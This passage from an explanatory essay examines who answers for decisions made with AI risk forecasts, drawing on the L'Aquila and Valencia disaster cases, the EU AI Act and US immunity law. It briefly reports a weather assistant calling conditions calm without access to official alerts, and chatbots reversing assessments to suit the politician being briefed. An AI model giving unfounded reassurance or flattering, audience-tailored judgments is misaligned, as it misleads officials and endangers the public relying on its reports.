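Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff often keep final responsibility for decisions made with a tool they had no say in adopting and may only partly understand. If a duty officer relies on a flood model running on last week's river levels, the agency head who left the data feed broken should answer for that error, though the officer should answer for ignoring any visible warning that the data were old.

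### A threshold that nobody voted for

Suppose a company sells the same flood-warning system to fifty counties and sets it to recommend evacuation at a 30% chance of flooding, the same point at which the chatbot's advice switched. That threshold implies that a miss is only about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, well below the invented county's ratio of 9.

Nobody in the county chose 2.3. Residents can vote out a commissioner who gives too little weight to a miss, but not a product manager, and most won't know there is a number to object to. The threshold looks like a technical setting because it usually appears alongside settings that are technical, such as how often the model updates.

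The company also has its own interests. It may lose customers who are tired of false alarms, or face lawsuits after a miss. Like a mayor's fear of blame, these pressures could push the threshold in either direction, and they may not reflect how much each kind of error harms the public.

A supplier's default threshold can still be better than what it replaces, since a company that has studied fifty counties may choose more sensibly than a mayor acting on instinct. The county can keep this benefit if its contract requires the company to state the threshold and the cost ratio it implies, to let the county change them, and to announce any update that would shift them. The commissioners would then have to approve the 30% threshold or replace it.

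Officials may pass chatbot answers up to ministers without anyone examining the trade-offs in them. Marsh (2026) describes this risk in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an interim report for the research group AlgorithmWatch.

### L'Aquila: a reassurance before an earthquake

In two prosecutions, neither involving AI, the courts had to distinguish the person who estimated the danger from the person who acted on it or spoke to the public.

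In March 2009 more than 100 tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, Italy, and an amateur seismologist alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, reconstruct the events that followed from over 1,100 pages of court documents. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of scientific experts in the city for 31 March. He told a regional politician by telephone that the meeting was a media move and that "we want to reassure and calm people".

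At the hour-long meeting, the scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One of them, Franco Barberi, added that L'Aquila lay in a seismic area and that a big earthquake would come sooner or later. But the media broadcast an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had given earlier that day. He had said that there was no danger, that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, and that people would do better to drink a glass of local wine than to worry. He can't have been reporting the scientists' conclusions, because he spoke before they met.

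On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge held that they had assessed the risk in a way that was "too approximate, generic and ineffective" and had wrongly reassured the public. They were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake, though many people understood the verdict that way.

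In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World (*L'Aquila verdict quashed*) that the ruling seemed right, because the scientists' analysis was technically correct and De Bernardinis had made the statements that played down the risk. She added that scientists must also take responsibility for how their findings are communicated. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a notice from INGV, the national institute where two of the scientists worked. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's sentence.

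Whether the reassurances caused the deaths remained in dispute. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*, a critique of the original conviction, argues that the prosecution never made clear whether the meeting, the press conference or the interview had caused the deaths. Civil courts have since refused compensation to the families of seven students who died. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the appeal judges found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the students, and ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs.

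The acquittals give some protection to forecasters who estimate a risk honestly. They would help an AI supplier less if its system gave the public a reassurance like De Bernardinis's, because turning "we can't rule it out" into "no danger" goes beyond estimating the probability.

### Valencia: an alert after the water arrived

On 29 October 2024 floods killed at least 225 people around the Spanish city of Valencia. The regional government sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m., according to The Olive Press' *Judge orders sacked emergency chiefs to explain* (2025). People had been calling the emergency number for help since 5:10 p.m., three hours earlier, as the investigating judge found from recordings described in Ara's *The DANA judge asserts that the Mazón government knew perfectly well*. (DANA is the Spanish name for the type of storm.)

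In March 2025 the judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, placed two people under investigation for negligent homicide and injury. They were Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and her emergencies chief, Emilio Argüeso. Pinedo reported for Reuters that the judge called the alert "late and wrong". She thought the coordination meeting, which began at 5 p.m., should have taken place that morning. In her view, officials had the information but ignored it, misunderstood it or failed to act on it.

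Pradas disputes this. She asked the judge to drop the case, arguing that testimony from the head of the river authority showed her government had too little information to warn people. The judge refused and wrote of "overwhelming evidence" of negligence, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*. Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert* reports, citing people present, that a technician who helped prepare the alert testified that Pradas had ordered staff not to send it until she authorised it.

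The judge also wanted to investigate Carlos Mazón, then the regional president, but Valencia's High Court refused in March 2026. Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón* explains that regional law gave sole command of the emergency to Pradas's department. The president would have had a legal duty to act only if he had declared a catastrophic emergency, which he never did. The court has since confirmed its refusal, according to Ara's *The Valencian High Court of Justice confirms its refusal to indict Mazón*. This division of responsibility is clear, but it has the uncomfortable effect that a leader who doesn't declare the emergency avoids the duty that would come with it.

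In October 2026 the judge wrote that there were "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre. She criticised the alert's wording and the two officials' ignorance of their powers, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). Barrionuevo's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026) reports her view that an alert telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives. No trial has begun. On 2 December the judge was still hearing witnesses, including two mayors, according to RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes"* (2026).

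| Case | Forecast at fault? | Message at fault? | Delay at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila, 2012 verdict | Yes, the risk assessment | Yes | No |
| L'Aquila, final verdict | No | Yes, one official's reassurance | No |
| Valencia, investigation so far | No | Yes, the alert's wording | Yes |

If the judge is right about Valencia, a more accurate AI forecast would have made little difference, because the officials didn't act on the information they had. A system that sent the alert automatically might have helped, but somebody would then have had to answer for the threshold that triggered it.

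### The law in December 2026

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to what it calls high-risk systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design them so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess in advance how most such systems could affect people's fundamental rights.

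These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October. Every organisation that uses AI in its work, including a town hall with a flood model, already has a weaker duty to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

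Annex III lists systems that sort emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. It also lists safety components used in managing road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't mention advice on evacuations, school closures or food recalls. A system that recommends evacuating a flooded town therefore probably won't count as high-risk, although one that decides which house gets the first rescue boat will.

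The 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now depends on whether the supplier intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so the supplier's description of the system affects which duties apply. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act covers anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

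A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim under it without proving negligence. No court has yet decided whether a badly calibrated probability makes a forecasting system defective.

In the United States, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, a system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services, dams and food safety is presumed to be high-impact. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their impact, train their operators and provide human oversight. After that, they had to stop using any system that didn't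 meet these requirements, unless they obtained a waiver. The memorandum could cover an AI system that a federal agency uses for food recalls, but it doesn't bind a county that uses one for evacuations.

People who sue the federal government over a warning face another obstacle. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over a *discretionary function*, a decision that involves judgement and rests on considerations of public policy, even if the official abused that discretion. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the families of fishermen who had drowned in a storm argued that the Weather Service had failed to repair a buoy that could have improved its forecast. They won at trial, but an appeals court held that the immunity applied. States have their own, varying versions of this immunity for local officials.

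The immunity doesn't protect an agency that breaks a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that a federal agency had licensed a polio vaccine without the test data its rules required. This gives agencies a reason to keep thresholds vague. If a federal agency required staff to order a recall whenever the probability passed 10%, and they ignored a 15% estimate, the agency could lose the immunity it would have kept by telling them to use their judgement. An agency can reduce this risk by publishing the threshold as a starting point and letting staff depart from it if they record their reasons.

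Immunity only blocks claims for money. It doesn't stop an inquiry, an election defeat or a prosecution.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over the system, and the technology keeps its reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut and cut the flow of cooling water. Much of the blame fell on them, although the control room had given them misleading information.

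An emergency manager could be in the same position. The weather assistant in Fadurudeen's test often described conditions as calm when it had no access to official alerts. A duty officer who read "no immediate threat" and took no action would be the obvious person to blame, though whoever built or bought a system without an alert feed would have made the larger mistake.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do the checking that the policies expect of them. In his view, requiring a human to approve each decision then makes a weak tool look safe enough to adopt, and gives the agency and the supplier somebody to blame. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able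 to review this evidence before the agency adopts the system.

People can sometimes do this checking. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores because they had independent information and time to use it. Green's proposal could also block a useful system. A county that orders one evacuation in a decade can't prove that its oversight works in real emergencies, and it has probably never tested its old method either. Storm drills with deliberate errors in the AI's advice would give it some evidence. A fairer rule might require those drills and a comparison with the old method.

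Taking the human out of the decision would not solve the problem Elish describes, because residents would then have nobody with the power to change the order and the duty to explain it. The person nearest the failure is also not always a scapegoat. De Bernardinis was the only one of the seven L'Aquila defendants whose conviction survived, and Bertolaso, who had planned the meeting as a media event, was not among them. That resembles a crumple zone, but De Bernardinis held a senior post and chose to tell people there was no danger.

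In the Valencia investigation, the suspects are the minister who had legal command and her emergencies chief, while the technicians who prepared the alert are witnesses. Investigators could pursue the senior officials because the law specified who was in command and a witness could describe who had held the alert back. An agency that adopts AI advice can protect its junior staff in the same way, by naming the person responsible for each task and recording what that person did.

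### What the record should contain

Reviewers of the L'Aquila case had poor records. Nobody recorded the expert meeting, and the formal minutes are dated the day of the earthquake. In Valencia, the recordings of emergency calls are stronger evidence because they have exact times and were not made with an inquiry in mind.

Suppose the AI recommends evacuating the invented county, the mayor overrides it, and a hurricane strikes. The bridge had closed that afternoon, and half the residents couldn't leave. A useful record might look like this.

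| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability | 12% chance of hurricane-force winds in the county, Tuesday 17:00, with the model's version and the time of its latest data |
| Threshold and its author | 10%, set by the county commissioners in May |
| Recommendation | "Evacuate", assuming that the bridge is open |
| Decision | No evacuation; the mayor, 17:40 |
| Reason for the override | The bridge closed at 14:20, which raises the threshold to 20% |
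| Alternatives considered | None |

Without this record, the public would know only that the mayor had ignored the AI and that people had died. A reviewer can use it to confirm when the bridge closed and to see that the mayor was right to reject a full evacuation at 12%.

The record also shows that the mayor should have ordered an evacuation of just the coast. It would have cost $0.5 million and, if half the people there could still leave, averted $6 million, so the threshold for the coast was about 8%. An inquiry that looked only at whether the mayor had overridden the AI would have missed this mistake.

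Officials should record their reasons for following advice as well as for overriding it. If only overrides need an explanation, disagreeing with the AI takes more work than following it. The system should also log when each official opened each forecast, because an official who delays may never make a decision to record.

Chatbots make this harder. Marsh reports that Germany's digital minister told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. The British government released seven of its technology secretary's prompts but rejected broader requests as "vexatious". In small tests by AlgorithmWatch, changing which politician a briefing was for could reverse a chatbot's assessment of the same evidence. The agency should therefore keep the prompt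 as well as the chatbot's answer.

It should also keep these records for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. The Valencia investigation is still running 25 months after the flood, and the L'Aquila prosecution ended more than six years after the earthquake.

Better records have a drawback, because officials who expect a court to read their notes may write less candidly or settle the important questions by telephone. Logging forecasts, thresholds and times automatically reduces this problem, since officials then have to write down only their reasons. It also saves time during an emergency.

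### Judging the process or the outcome

These records let people judge an official by how they decided. Judging by outcomes would punish most mayors who correctly evacuate at a 12% chance of disaster, because the disaster usually doesn't happen. The Berlin court that dismissed the vegetable growers' claims came close to judging how the officials decided.

This standard also has weaknesses. An agency can fill in the whole form and still decide badly, and if it writes the procedure itself, it may write one that is easy to satisfy. Reviewers may treat following the AI as the approved process, which would give mayors another reason to fear overriding it.

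There is also evidence that judging people by results can improve their estimates. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy forecast more accurately than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge with others.

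The tournament gave forecasters many questions and regular feedback, which suits people and companies that estimate probabilities. A county can fairly judge an AI supplier on a hundred forecasts, and a supplier whose forecasts are badly calibrated should lose the contract even if its method is careful. The county can't judge a mayor by results in this way if the mayor orders only one evacuation in a term, so it has to examine the mayor's reasoning.

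Hindsight can distort a review of the process too. A county could ask outside emergency managers to judge the record before they learn what the storm did, and mix in records from storms that turned away. Including those records would also identify a mayor who ignored a 30% chance and was lucky, since an inquiry held after a disaster would miss that case.

People who lost relatives may find it unjust that a careful mayor faces no penalty. Governments can partly address this by compensating people without first having to establish who was at fault, as the European Union did for growers after the cucumber warning. The families of the L'Aquila students, however, had to prove in court that a reassurance had caused the deaths, and were billed for legal costs when they failed.
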